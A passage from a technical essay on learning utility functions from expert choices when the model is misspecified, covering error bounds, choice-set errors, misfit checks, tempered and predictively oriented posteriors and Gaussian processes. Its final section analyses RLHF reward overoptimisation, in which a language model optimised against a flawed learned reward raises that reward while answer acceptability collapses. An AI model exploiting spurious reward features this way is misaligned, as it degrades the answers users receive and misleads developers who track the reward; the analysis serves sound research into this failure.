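E‖θ̂ − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed choices from the true ones)

The bound holds in expectation over data sets, so the result from one unlucky sample can be worse than the bound without contradicting it. The guaranteed accuracy of θ improves as the model of the expert improves.

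The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For a Boltzmann choice between an option worth θ and an option worth 0, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. This is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only about 0.0066 at θ = 5, where the choice is nearly certain. Since c can be no larger than the curvature at any θ under consideration, allowing values up to 5 raises the multiplier 2/c from 8 to about 300. Even a small divergence of 0.01 per choice would then permit a squared error of 3. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, their formula allows a divergence of 33 per choice, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

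Hong and colleagues measured this error in experiments. In three small grid worlds, an expert could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal of unknown value. They made the simulated experts short-sighted, or overconfident that their moves would go as intended, and the error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence. The same held in a moon-landing game where the landing pad's position was unknown. They also recorded ten people playing the game, most of whom underestimated gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play to that policy. The inferred position became more accurate throughout the shift. This is an easy test, because mixing in the true policy corrects every error at once, while a real improvement in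 the psychological model might fix one bias and leave another exposed.

The two pairs of results can both be true because the reward function can vary much more in one pair than in the other. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including the enormous rewards that cancel at one discount factor and not at another. In the grid worlds, only one number is unknown. If a person with a discount factor of 0.94 is indifferent between the waypoint and a goal seven steps further away, the goal is worth 1/0.94⁷, or 1.54, to them. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 will infer 1.43. The same mistake about discounting had unlimited consequences in the room, but here it makes the inferred value 7% too low. Skalse and Abate already noted in their 2023 paper that restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples, at least if only a single transition carries any reward.

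Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues about whether such restrictions are realistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. They also argue that two reward functions can have nearly equal parameters and still rank every policy in opposite order, and that nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this and give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. Using a narrower formula protects against errors in the choice model, but it also makes it more likely that the formula cannot represent the expert's true utility function.

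A newer bound splits the damage into a part that data can remove and a part that they can't. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. Their main theorems assume that the expert is Boltzmann-like with a known precision. An appendix relaxes this to an expert who behaves as if they had slightly different weights. Up to constant factors, the value lost by acting on the learned rewards is then at most

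(a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/number of demonstrations) + (the expert's own shortfall)

The second term is the value the expert loses through their own mistakes, judged by their true weights, and collecting more demonstrations does not remove it. If the expert differs from the model only in precision, β, the shortfall is at most a constant times (β_true/β_assumed − 1)², so the bound for a 10% error is a twenty-fifth of the bound for a 50% error. A wrong β causes a loss here, though it did not for Skalse and Abate, because the measure of value used here includes a reward for randomness and therefore depends on scale.

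However, the bound covers only very small departures. It requires the expert's apparent weights to be close to the true ones, and closer still when demonstrations are long. Villin and colleagues use demonstrations of 100 steps and a precision of 20 in their experiments. With those settings, the two sets of weights would have to agree to within about 0.000005, when the weights themselves can have a length of 1. A 10% error in β would break that condition unless the weights were extremely small. The bound is even less applicable to Alice, because the appendix doesn't cover an expert whose behaviour no nearby reward function would produce.

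### Options that the expert never had

A choice model also needs a list of what the expert could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines errors in this list. According to Skalse and Abate, it shows that these errors can in some cases have catastrophic effects.

In the fertiliser example, suppose the local shop stocks only doses 2 and 3. The agronomist would prefer dose 1, but buys dose 2 about 95% of the time because dose 3 is worse. A planner who sees the receipts and knows what the shop stocked learns only that dose 2 beats dose 3 by about 3 units. A planner who believes that doses 0 and 1 were also on sale has to explain why the agronomist never bought them. In class Q, only a steep curve that rises through doses 0 and 1 and turns down just before dose 3 can explain this. As receipts accumulate, the peak of the best-fitting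 curve moves towards dose 2.5, which has a true utility of −1.25. Steinhardt and Evans describe the general pattern, in which an algorithm that wrongly assumes people could have taken an action may conclude that they place a high value on not taking it.

The opposite mistake, overlooking an option that the expert had but passed over, is milder. Under Boltzmann choice, the relative probabilities of two options don't depend on what else is available, so the planner loses some evidence but draws no false conclusion from the remaining options. A planner who is unsure whether the expert had an option is therefore safer leaving it out, provided that the expert does choose by the Boltzmann formula.

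### An expert who looks careless

If the utility formula lacks something that the expert cares about, the expert's choices will look erratic from inside the formula. Bobu and colleagues turned this into a warning signal. Instead of fixing β in advance, their robot infers it together with θ. After each demonstration or correction u, it updates a joint distribution b:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

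where P(u | θ, β) is the Boltzmann formula. Since doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, Bobu and colleagues keep θ at length 1, so that β alone carries the scale. An expert who pursues something the formula can express will produce a high β at the right θ. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ, no member of the class makes sense of what the expert did, and the robot can stop and ask. A low β also protects the estimate of θ automatically. At β = 0 every θ gives the same probabilities, so the update leaves the robot's beliefs about θ unchanged.

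For ratings, the noise level σ has the same role as β. If the planner uses class L and estimates σ from many ratings of doses from 0 to 3, the estimate will be about 1.12, because the line's misfit adds to the agronomist's noise of 0.5. An estimate more than twice the agronomist's usual noise level is a clear sign of misfit. For doses from 0 to 1, the estimate would be 0.51, and the planner would need some 3,400 ratings to distinguish it reliably from 0.5. As before, the misfit is hardest to detect from the narrow range of doses, which also leads to the worst decision.

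Bobu and colleagues tried the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's formula had features for efficient movement, distance to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | In the formula? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β at the right weights for 10 of the 12 people |
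| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every θ |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

The last two rows show different kinds of failure. From the new starting position, some people's paths avoided the laptop as well as their own bodies, so the robot had an explanation that fit the paths well but was wrong. In the table task, people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path under the robot's formula dropped it to table height at once and kept it there. Natural human movement therefore looked like error, even though the formula contained the right feature.

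A joint update is too slow while the arm is moving, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already devised a short cut for physical corrections. When a person pushes the arm with force u, the robot calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose k is 7 and the push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9.5, β̂ is 7, and the person was probably trying to change those features. If it is 3, β̂ is 0.5, and most of the effort went into something that the robot doesn't measure.

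From β̂ the robot computes p, the probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows, and then updates its weights:

θ_new = θ_old − α w ΔΦ

w = p exp(−θ_new · ΔΦ) / [p exp(−θ_new · ΔΦ) + (1 − p) (λ/π)^(k/2) exp(−λ‖ΔΦ‖²)]

ΔΦ is the change in the features that the push caused, α is a step size, and λ sets how large a change the robot expects from an irrelevant push. The minus sign is there because the weights here measure costs. A push that brings the cup closer to the table raises the cost of distance from it. Earlier methods in effect set w = 1 for every push. When p is near zero, so is w, and the robot barely changes its weights.

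To learn how β̂ relates to relevance, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once during each movement, for a stated purpose. β̂ was significantly higher when its formula included the relevant feature than when it did not (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then compared the new method with the w = 1 method on four tasks. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in only two of them. When the feature was missing, the new method ended closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When it was present, the methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (F(1, 7) = 9.15, with a stated p of 0.0046, though those degrees of freedom would give about 0.02). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between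 the methods.

The method keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person was trying to teach. The method also needs examples in which someone already knows which corrections are relevant. Here, those examples came from the same arm and the same features as the final test. A designer with a new robot would have to collect them again.

Carelessness by the expert and a feature missing from the model can produce the same β. Repeating questions helps to tell them apart. If the agronomist rates dose 2 ten times, the spread of those ratings reflects only the agronomist's noise, whatever formula the planner uses. If that spread is 0.5 but the spread around the fitted line is 1.12, noise doesn't explain all of the error, so the line is wrong.

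### Checking the model's predictions

Statisticians have a more general tool, the posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data that the fitted model would produce. The planner draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates a complete set of ratings with the choice model, and computes some summary T of the simulated set. After many repetitions, the planner looks at where the summary of the real ratings falls:

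p = share of simulated data sets with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)

A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the expert's. The draws of θ are already available from Markov chain Monte Carlo, so the check requires little computation beyond the simulation.

The check's power depends heavily on the summary T. Consider a planner who uses class L and has 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1. If T is the total squared distance of the ratings from the fitted line, a check at the 5% level detects that the line is wrong only about one time in ten, because the curvature adds little to T compared with the noise. The planner could instead fit a curve from class Q to each data set and let T be the weight on the squared dose. In data simulated from straight lines, this weight centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.45. In the agronomist's ratings it centres on −1, and a two-sided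 check detects the error about 61% of the time. This summary works better because it measures curvature, but a planner who suspected curvature could have used class Q from the start. A general-purpose summary can be used without suspecting a particular error, but it has little power against small errors.

A posterior predictive check also uses the same ratings twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. Holding some ratings back for testing avoids this, but which ratings the planner holds back matters more than how many. If the test ratings are a random sample of doses from 0 to 1, the best line predicts them almost as well as the true curve would, losing an average of 0.025 in log probability per rating. If the planner instead fits the line to doses below 0.5 and tests it on dose 1, the line predicts a utility of 1.63 when the true utility is 1, and the loss is 0.78 per rating, about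 30 times as much. A planner who intends to apply the utility function somewhere new should test it on the held-out options that least resemble the ones used for fitting.

Held-out choices can also reveal a wrong choice model. The planner who overlooked the agronomist's default bias fitted the answers to the original questions perfectly. A new question offers dose 1 or dose 0.5, neither of which is the default. The fitted curve predicts that the agronomist will pick dose 1 in 47% of answers, but the true figure is 56%. About 115 answers to this question would be enough to detect the difference.

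Even then the planner would know only that something was wrong. The planner could add default bias to the choice model, or add a feature to the utility formula that represents a fixed dislike of applying any fertiliser. Both repairs predict the same answers to every question so far, but they lead to different decisions if the dislike is large enough to outweigh the benefit of dose 1. To distinguish them, the planner would have to change what the agronomist gets by default, for instance by making dose 1 the standard treatment and asking whether to depart from it.

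### Values that leave no trace

All these tests compare what the expert did with what the model predicts, so they can only detect a value that changed what the expert did. Suppose the agronomist's true utility is 2d − d² minus five times the amount of fertiliser that reaches a river, and every field in the data lies far from any river, so the extra term is zero for every option. The planner's class Q then fits as well as any model could, β looks high, and the model passes the predictive checks and the tests on held-out ratings, however the planner splits them. The error will not show until the planner encounters a field beside a river.

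The same happens if the missing quantity is not zero but merely equal across the options in each choice. If every option in a set carries the same amount c of a feature with weight w, the Boltzmann formula becomes

exp(β(U(a) + wc)) / Σ_b exp(β(U(b) + wc)) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b))

and w drops out. The orders test of Milli and colleagues, which looks for orders that no set of weights can explain, has the same blind spot.

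If the formula had a term for the river, its weight would stay as uncertain as the weight on lava did in Lavaland, and a risk-averse planner could avoid riverbanks. Without that term, every sample from the posterior treats the riverside field like any other.

Collecting data under more varied conditions reduces the number of values that can stay hidden. Villin and colleagues show this for weights that are in the formula. Some changes in the weights don't affect an expert's behaviour in a given environment, for example because they concern places the expert cannot reach. No number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal these changes, but demonstrations in a different one may. In Villin and colleagues' bound for a new environment, whatever remains hidden in all the training environments adds an error that doesn't shrink with more data. The planner cannot choose environments to reveal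 a feature that nobody has thought of, but a random sample of fields is more likely than a convenient sample to include a riverbank.

Observing Bob in more varied environments does not help, because he would smoke in almost any of them. If he wants to quit, the evidence has to come from something other than his everyday choices. Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible source, the choices people make after long thought, advice or a trial period. Several writers consider these choices a better guide to what people value, but Steinhardt and Evans wrote that turning this idea into a practical and safe algorithm was still an unsolved problem.

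## Changing the posterior or enlarging the model class

A failed check shows a planner that the model is wrong, but the planner still has to choose a dose. The planner can keep the formula and calculate a different posterior from the same ratings, or add utility functions to the model class until it contains something closer to what the expert wants.

### Giving the data less weight

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, which statisticians call the learning rate:

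P_η(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ)^η × P(θ)

At η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. When the ratings have Gaussian noise of known variance, setting η to 0.5 widens the posterior as much as throwing away half the ratings would.

In class L, 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1 and a flat prior give the slope a posterior mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.087/√η. A slope of zero is within two standard deviations of the mean only if η is about 0.02 or lower, which gives the 100 ratings the weight of two. With 10,000 ratings, η would have to be about 0.0002 or lower.

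Even then the centre of the posterior stays at 1.25, so a planner who maximises average utility still applies dose 3. A prior centred on zero would pull the slope towards zero as η falls, but never past it, so the decision would be the same. A planner who maximises the 5% quantile would switch to applying nothing only if η were below about 0.013. The switch would be to nothing rather than a middle dose because every line in the class is highest at one end.

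### A regression that preferred worse and worse models

Tempering is more useful when the class contains a good answer that the ordinary posterior fails to find. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built an example with ordinary linear regression. They tossed a fair coin for each observation. On heads, every feature and the outcome were zero. On tails, they drew up to 50 features from standard normal distributions and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/20.

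The statistical model could use any number of features from 0 to 50, and its prior favoured small numbers. It included the true relationship between features and outcome. It was wrong only in assuming that every observation had the same amount of noise, when half had none. An agronomist who always rates an untreated field at exactly zero, but rates fields given other doses less precisely, would produce similar data.

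As observations accumulated, the posterior moved to formulas with more and more features, when it should have settled on four, and it predicted badly. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 features. When they made the noise uniform, the same prior and formulas worked very well.

Bayes' rule compares formulas by P(data), which is a product of averaged predictions:

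P(data) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor of P(data) averages the predictions of all weights still plausible after the earlier observations. A formula with many features can therefore get a high P(data) even if every individual set of weights predicts badly, as long as their average predicts well. In this example, very different weights made nearly the same prediction at the easy points, where every feature was zero, and disagreed elsewhere. Their average was precise at the easy points and vague at the others, which matched the real pattern of noise better than any single set of weights could.

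Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. After about 90 observations in one run, the averaged predictions had beaten the best single member by more than 30 units of log probability. If the model and prior were right, the chance of such a lead would be below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

The example also makes the theorems of Kleijn and van der Vaart less reassuring. These theorems require stronger conditions than those that suffice when the model is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that the posterior would keep failing indefinitely with unlimited features, though their experiments suggest it would.

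### SafeBayes

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It goes through the observations in order and gives each candidate η the score

Σᵢ E[−log p(yᵢ | θ)]

where E is an average over the tempered posterior from the observations before yᵢ. The η with the lowest total wins. Because the score takes the logarithm before averaging, a collection of bad weights scores badly even if its averaged prediction is good. The usual Bayesian criterion averages first, and when Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose η, the predictions remained poor.

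The main experiment used 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. SafeBayes quickly found the right number of features, and adding more candidate features hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is the best one could expect when half of the observations carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a related example with polynomials and 100 observations, it chose an η of about 0.4.

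A small η works here for a reason that Grünwald and van Ommen make precise. They define a new model

f_η(x, y | θ) = f*(x, y) × [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)]^η

where f* is the true distribution of the data and θ* is the best-fitting parameter. At θ = θ* the bracket equals 1, so the new model contains the truth. If η is small enough for f_η to be a valid probability distribution, Bayes' rule applied to this model gives exactly the tempered posterior. Theorems about correct models then apply, and the posterior converges on θ*, although it takes longer by a factor of roughly 1/η.

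Converging on θ* is good in their regression, where θ* describes the true relationship, but not in class L. With a flat prior, η changes the spread of the posterior in class L but not its mean. SafeBayes always scores a wider posterior worse, so it would leave η at 1 and the planner would apply dose 3.

### Other ways to choose η

Many methods choose η so that credible intervals have the right width. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes two of them. Lyddon and colleagues match the information in the tempered posterior to that in a posterior obtained by resampling the data. Syring and Martin repeat the Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling until the intervals reach their nominal coverage.

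For class L, matching the sandwich covariance requires an η of about 0.16 if the planner draws doses at random from 0 to 3. For doses from 0 to 1, it requires an η of about 0.94, which barely changes the posterior, although this range leads the planner to the most harmful dose. These methods correct the uncertainty about θ*, and ratings of doses from 0 to 1 determine θ* well. With several parameters, the methods may not correct even this uncertainty, since Jewson points out that a single η cannot in general give every parameter the right posterior width.

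Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model, the p-value from their check cannot distinguish between learning rates. Class L shows why this happens in large samples. After 100 ratings, the predicted variance of a rating of dose 1 is 0.25 from the noise plus 0.0075/η from uncertainty about the slope, and the second term becomes negligible as ratings accumulate.

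There is no agreed method for estimating η. *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on η and that some ways of estimating it are unstable when data are scarce.

### Coarsened posteriors and other measures of fit

A coarsened posterior conditions on the model producing data close to what the planner observed, rather than exactly those data. This makes sense if the planner believes the formula is nearly right. For large samples, tempering can approximate a coarsened posterior, in which case the posterior's centre again stays almost where it was.

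A Gibbs posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with some other loss ℓ:

P(θ | data) ∝ exp(−w ℓ(data, θ)) × P(θ)

Here the designer can choose a loss that limits the influence of extreme ratings. The agronomist typed 10 instead of 1, which raised the slope in class L by about 0.27. A loss that grows linearly rather than quadratically once the error exceeds about 0.67 would reduce the shift to about 0.03.

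Choosing the weight w takes as much care as choosing η. Doubling the loss narrows the posterior without changing the best-fitting parameter, and the loss doesn't determine its own scale. Different losses can also lead to different best-fitting parameters when the model is wrong. But for class L, any reasonable loss still selects an upward-sloping line from ratings of doses between 0 and 1.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

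Tempered and Gibbs posteriors usually still narrow to a point as data accumulate. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a posterior that can stay spread out. Bayes' rule chooses the distribution q over θ that minimises

−Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

and the predictively oriented posterior minimises

−Σᵢ log E_q[p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

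In the ordinary version, each parameter value gets its own score and q averages the scores, so with enough data the best q puts all its probability on the best value. The new version averages the predictions and then scores the result. If two parameter values predict better together than either does alone, q keeps probability on both.

The model class for the indifferent expert might contain only two utility functions, one predicting that the expert picks the first option 75% of the time and the other 25%. If the expert picks the first option 55 times in 100, Bayes' rule gives the first function nearly all the probability. The predictively oriented posterior gives the two functions probabilities of about 60% and 40%, because that mixture predicts 55%. With more data, these probabilities approach an equal split, and a planner who averages the two utility functions will correctly conclude that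 the expert is indifferent.

The main theorem of McLatchie and colleagues compares the two kinds of posterior under the same score. It covers three situations:

- If the model is correct, the predictively oriented posterior predicts almost as well as the ordinary one. The possible disadvantage shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n for well-behaved scores.
- If some mixture of members predicts better than the best single member, the new posterior predicts strictly better on average once there are enough data.
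- If some mixture reproduces the true distribution exactly, the predictions converge to the truth.

If no mixture improves on the best single member, both posteriors concentrate around that member.

In one experiment, McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a square. The label was always 0 in one corner, always 1 in the opposite corner, and random in the other two. They fitted logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary between the labels. The ordinary posterior concentrated on a single boundary and made overconfident predictions in the random corners. The new posterior spread over several boundaries and came close to the true probabilities. An equal mixture of a vertical and a horizontal boundary can do this because the two boundaries predict the same label in two corners and different labels in the other two. An expert who judges half of the options by one feature and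 half by another would produce data like this.

They also predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression. The ordinary posterior's intervals were systematically overconfident at nominal levels above 90%, while the new posterior's coverage was far better.

The spread can be hard to interpret. In data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the new posterior for the parameter that relates a neighbourhood's house prices to those around it had two peaks, one between 0.8 and 1.0 and a smaller one between 1.2 and 1.4. McLatchie and colleagues see the peaks as evidence of two groups, one of them a small set of very expensive neighbourhoods. But the data set records every price above $50,000 as $50,000, so the smaller peak may be partly due to this cap.

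McLatchie and colleagues describe a parameter's weight as the share of the data that the parameter explains best, which differs from the probability that the parameter describes the expert. A planner who finds two peaks in these weights may be dealing with two kinds of expert, one expert who uses two criteria, or one expert whose utility function the formula cannot represent.

### What the new posterior costs

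The ordinary Metropolis–Hastings ratio doesn't work here, because how useful one parameter is depends on which others are in the mixture. McLatchie and colleagues instead move a group of samples together, each responding to all the others. The classification experiment used 64 samples and 10,000 steps. They acknowledge that simple implementations are infeasible for problems with many parameters, take a lot of computation and need careful tuning, but they hope purpose-built algorithms can overcome these limits.

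White and colleagues used a method that requires less computation because it restricts q to normal distributions, but the averaged prediction was still difficult to estimate. With 100 random samples, their estimate of the new objective was off by as much as 600%, compared with about 20% for the ordinary one. An accurate estimate took about 10,000 samples. Each sample requires a run of the model, and every step of the optimisation requires a new estimate.

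Another drawback is that, if the model is correct, the posterior in the theorem narrows in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving its width takes 16 times as much data instead of four. McLatchie and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate used in their proof, not to the method itself. The new posterior also fails the requirement of Bissiri and colleagues that updating in two stages should give the same result as updating once, so a planner cannot simply update it after each new answer. The planner also cannot rely on Good's theorem about the value of information, which assumes updating by Bayes' rule.

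SafeBayes takes logarithms before averaging so that it ignores what bad members predict together, while the predictively oriented posterior averages first so that it can use their combined prediction. The better choice depends on whether the planner wants to forecast the agronomist's next rating, which requires the averaged prediction, or to choose a dose, which requires the utility function. Good averaged predictions don't guarantee a good estimate of that function. In the regression by Grünwald and van Ommen, they occurred alongside a badly wrong estimate of the relationship between features and outcome.

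### Misfit where the expert gave ratings, and doses nobody rated

The line in class L fits imperfectly, so the predictively oriented posterior keeps some spread even with unlimited ratings. If q is a normal distribution and the agronomist rates doses from 0 to 1, the slope settles at a mean of about 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The predicted utility of dose 3 is then about 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but its true utility is −3. A slope of zero is more than seven standard deviations below the mean, so the planner chooses dose 3 under both the average rule and the 5% quantile rule.

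The spread is small because a line describes the agronomist's utility fairly well between 0 and 1. The spread measures the line's misfit at the rated doses, so it would be a good guide to dose 3 only if the line were about equally wrong there.

Ratings from 0 to 3 give a much larger standard deviation, about 0.66, which correctly reflects that no line fits. But the mean slope rises from −0.25 under the ordinary posterior to 0.15. The ordinary fit depends most on the high doses, where a change of slope has the largest effect. In the new posterior, predictions for high doses already vary widely, so errors there matter less. A planner who maximises average utility would now apply dose 3 instead of nothing, while one who maximises the 5% quantile would still apply nothing. The new posterior predicts the ratings better but makes the average-utility decision worse, and its added spread helps only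 a planner whose decision rule uses it.

White and colleagues leave extrapolation with this kind of posterior to future work. They add that the common shortcut of predicting each observation separately, ignoring correlations between observations, could make extrapolation less reliable.

### Adding features

A larger model class can represent the planner's ignorance about dose 3 directly. After 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1, a posterior in class Q centred on the true values gives dose 3 a mean utility of −3 and a standard deviation of about 3. The planner can see that dose 3 is probably bad and that the ratings provide little information about it.

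Milli and colleagues found surplus features much less harmful than missing ones, but the fertiliser example shows that they can still cause trouble. Suppose the planner adds the cubed dose, which has no effect on the agronomist's utility. With flat priors and 100 ratings from 0 to 1, the three formulas compare as follows:

| Formula | Standard deviation of the utility of dose 3 | Share of planners who apply dose 3 if they maximise the average | Dose with the highest 5% quantile |
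|---|---|---|---|
| Dose only (class L) | 0.26 | practically all | 3 |
| Dose and squared dose (class Q) | 3.0 | 4% | 0.82 |
| Dose, squared dose and cubed dose | 32 | 45% | 0.86 |

The third column covers many hypothetical planners who each collect their own ratings, while the last uses a posterior centred on the best-fitting values. The cubic formula can represent the true utility function, but almost half of the planners who use it and maximise the average would apply dose 3, because their estimates for that dose are almost entirely noise. Cautious planners are barely affected. The large standard deviation also makes it obvious that a planner should ask about dose 3, since one rating there would reduce it from 32 to about 0.5.

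Adding a term to a model can also distort the estimates of its original parameters. White and colleagues inferred how fast groundwater carries a contaminant and how quickly the contaminant diffuses, using a model that ignored variation in the material the water flows through. They added a term with two unknown parameters to approximate the missing effect. Predictions improved and the estimate of diffusion became less biased, but the estimate of the water's speed became more biased. The ordinary posterior remained overconfident even with the extra term. Combining the term with a predictively oriented posterior gave narrower predictions that still covered the data.

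### Utility functions without a fixed formula

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, so the designer doesn't have to choose a list of features such as squares and cubes. The designer specifies an average function and how strongly the utilities of any two options are correlated. A common choice for the covariance between doses d and d′ is

k(d, d′) = s² exp(−(d − d′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here, s is how much utilities typically vary, and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. Benavoli recommends Gaussian processes for learning preferences because they allow nonlinear utilities, adjust their complexity to the data and provide uncertainty estimates.

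Suppose the planner sets ℓ to 0.5, s to 3 and the average function to zero. The utilities of doses 1 and 3 then have a correlation of about 0.0003, so the planner learns almost nothing about dose 3 from ratings of doses between 0 and 1. The utility of dose 3 keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3, and a planner who maximises expected utility chooses a dose near 1. This good result depends on the prior. If the average function were 2 everywhere, dose 3 would keep an expected utility of 2 whatever the agronomist said about low doses, and it would look better than dose 1. A much larger ℓ would make the planner extend the observed curve to dose 3.

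Exact Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, and memory proportional to its square. Going from 100 ratings to 10,000 therefore multiplies the time by a million. Benavoli notes that well-established approximations can make this growth roughly linear.

Neural networks can also represent many shapes, but in Villarraga and Daziano's smaller data sets they gave reliable intervals only when combined with a linear formula. A simple part that is roughly right can make up for limited data. It also gives the planner weights that a person can interpret, which Jewson considers a reason not to abandon simple models too readily.

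Neither method can represent a quantity that is missing from its inputs, such as a field's distance from a river. If the designer adds that distance to a Gaussian process's inputs, the correlation formula determines how uncertain the planner is about places unlike those the agronomist has rated.

### Several formulas at once

A planner who can't decide between formulas can give each one a prior probability. Following Bayes' rule, the planner then multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that formula, and uses the results as weights to average utilities over all the formulas.

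Suppose classes L and Q each start with a 50% probability, the prior on θ₁ is flat in both, and the 100 ratings from 0 to 1 give the typical estimates. The prior on θ₂, the curvature in class Q, is normal with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation turns out to decide which dose the planner applies:

| Prior standard deviation of θ₂ | Posterior probability of class Q | Dose with the highest average utility | True utility |
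|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.35 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.16 | −0.34 |
| 100 | 5% | 3 | −3 |

A wide prior spreads class Q's probability over curves far steeper than anything in the data, even though it may seem like a modest assumption. This lowers the average likelihood of class Q and makes the straight line look better by comparison. More ratings would eventually favour class Q under any of these priors, but with only 100 ratings the choice of prior needs justification. A designer could base the prior on curves from other agronomists, much as Chajewska and Koller based theirs on earlier patients.

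The regression by Grünwald and van Ommen also averaged over several formulas, and it failed even though one of them described the true relationship. Its noise model was wrong, and each extra feature gave the posterior another way to compensate for the error. A planner who enlarges the utility formula therefore also has to check the choice model. If the agronomist rates some doses much more consistently than others, the planner can let the noise vary with the dose or use SafeBayes to give the data less weight.

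## Uncertain reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn utility functions from people's judgements. No simple formula describes a good answer, so people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally uses a single reward model as if it were exactly right.

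### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual method. A reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number. The method assumes that a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. For a single comparison, −log P is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores that answer 2 points lower.

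Minimising this average maximises the likelihood, so the trained network is a point estimate of a utility function. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the network returns a single number with no indication of how certain that number is.

The second algorithm changes the language model to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

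The penalty keeps the new model close to the original, whose answers resemble the ones people compared. The best model under this penalty gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and τ is the weight on the penalty. As τ shrinks, the model concentrates on the answers with the highest reward.

### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

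Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is the score for a spurious feature, such as length, that people happened to favor when comparing answers, and α measures how closely the reward follows q. In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the language model can give three answers. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The values of q for the three answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the values of s are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The learned rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

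This reward would pass an ordinary check, since its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 across the original model's answers. The correlation is high because the third answer is rare. Gans gives the acceptability for the first and last rows below, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Penalty τ | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.552 | 0.743 |
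| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while acceptability rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A developer who sees only the learned reward can't tell when to stop optimising.

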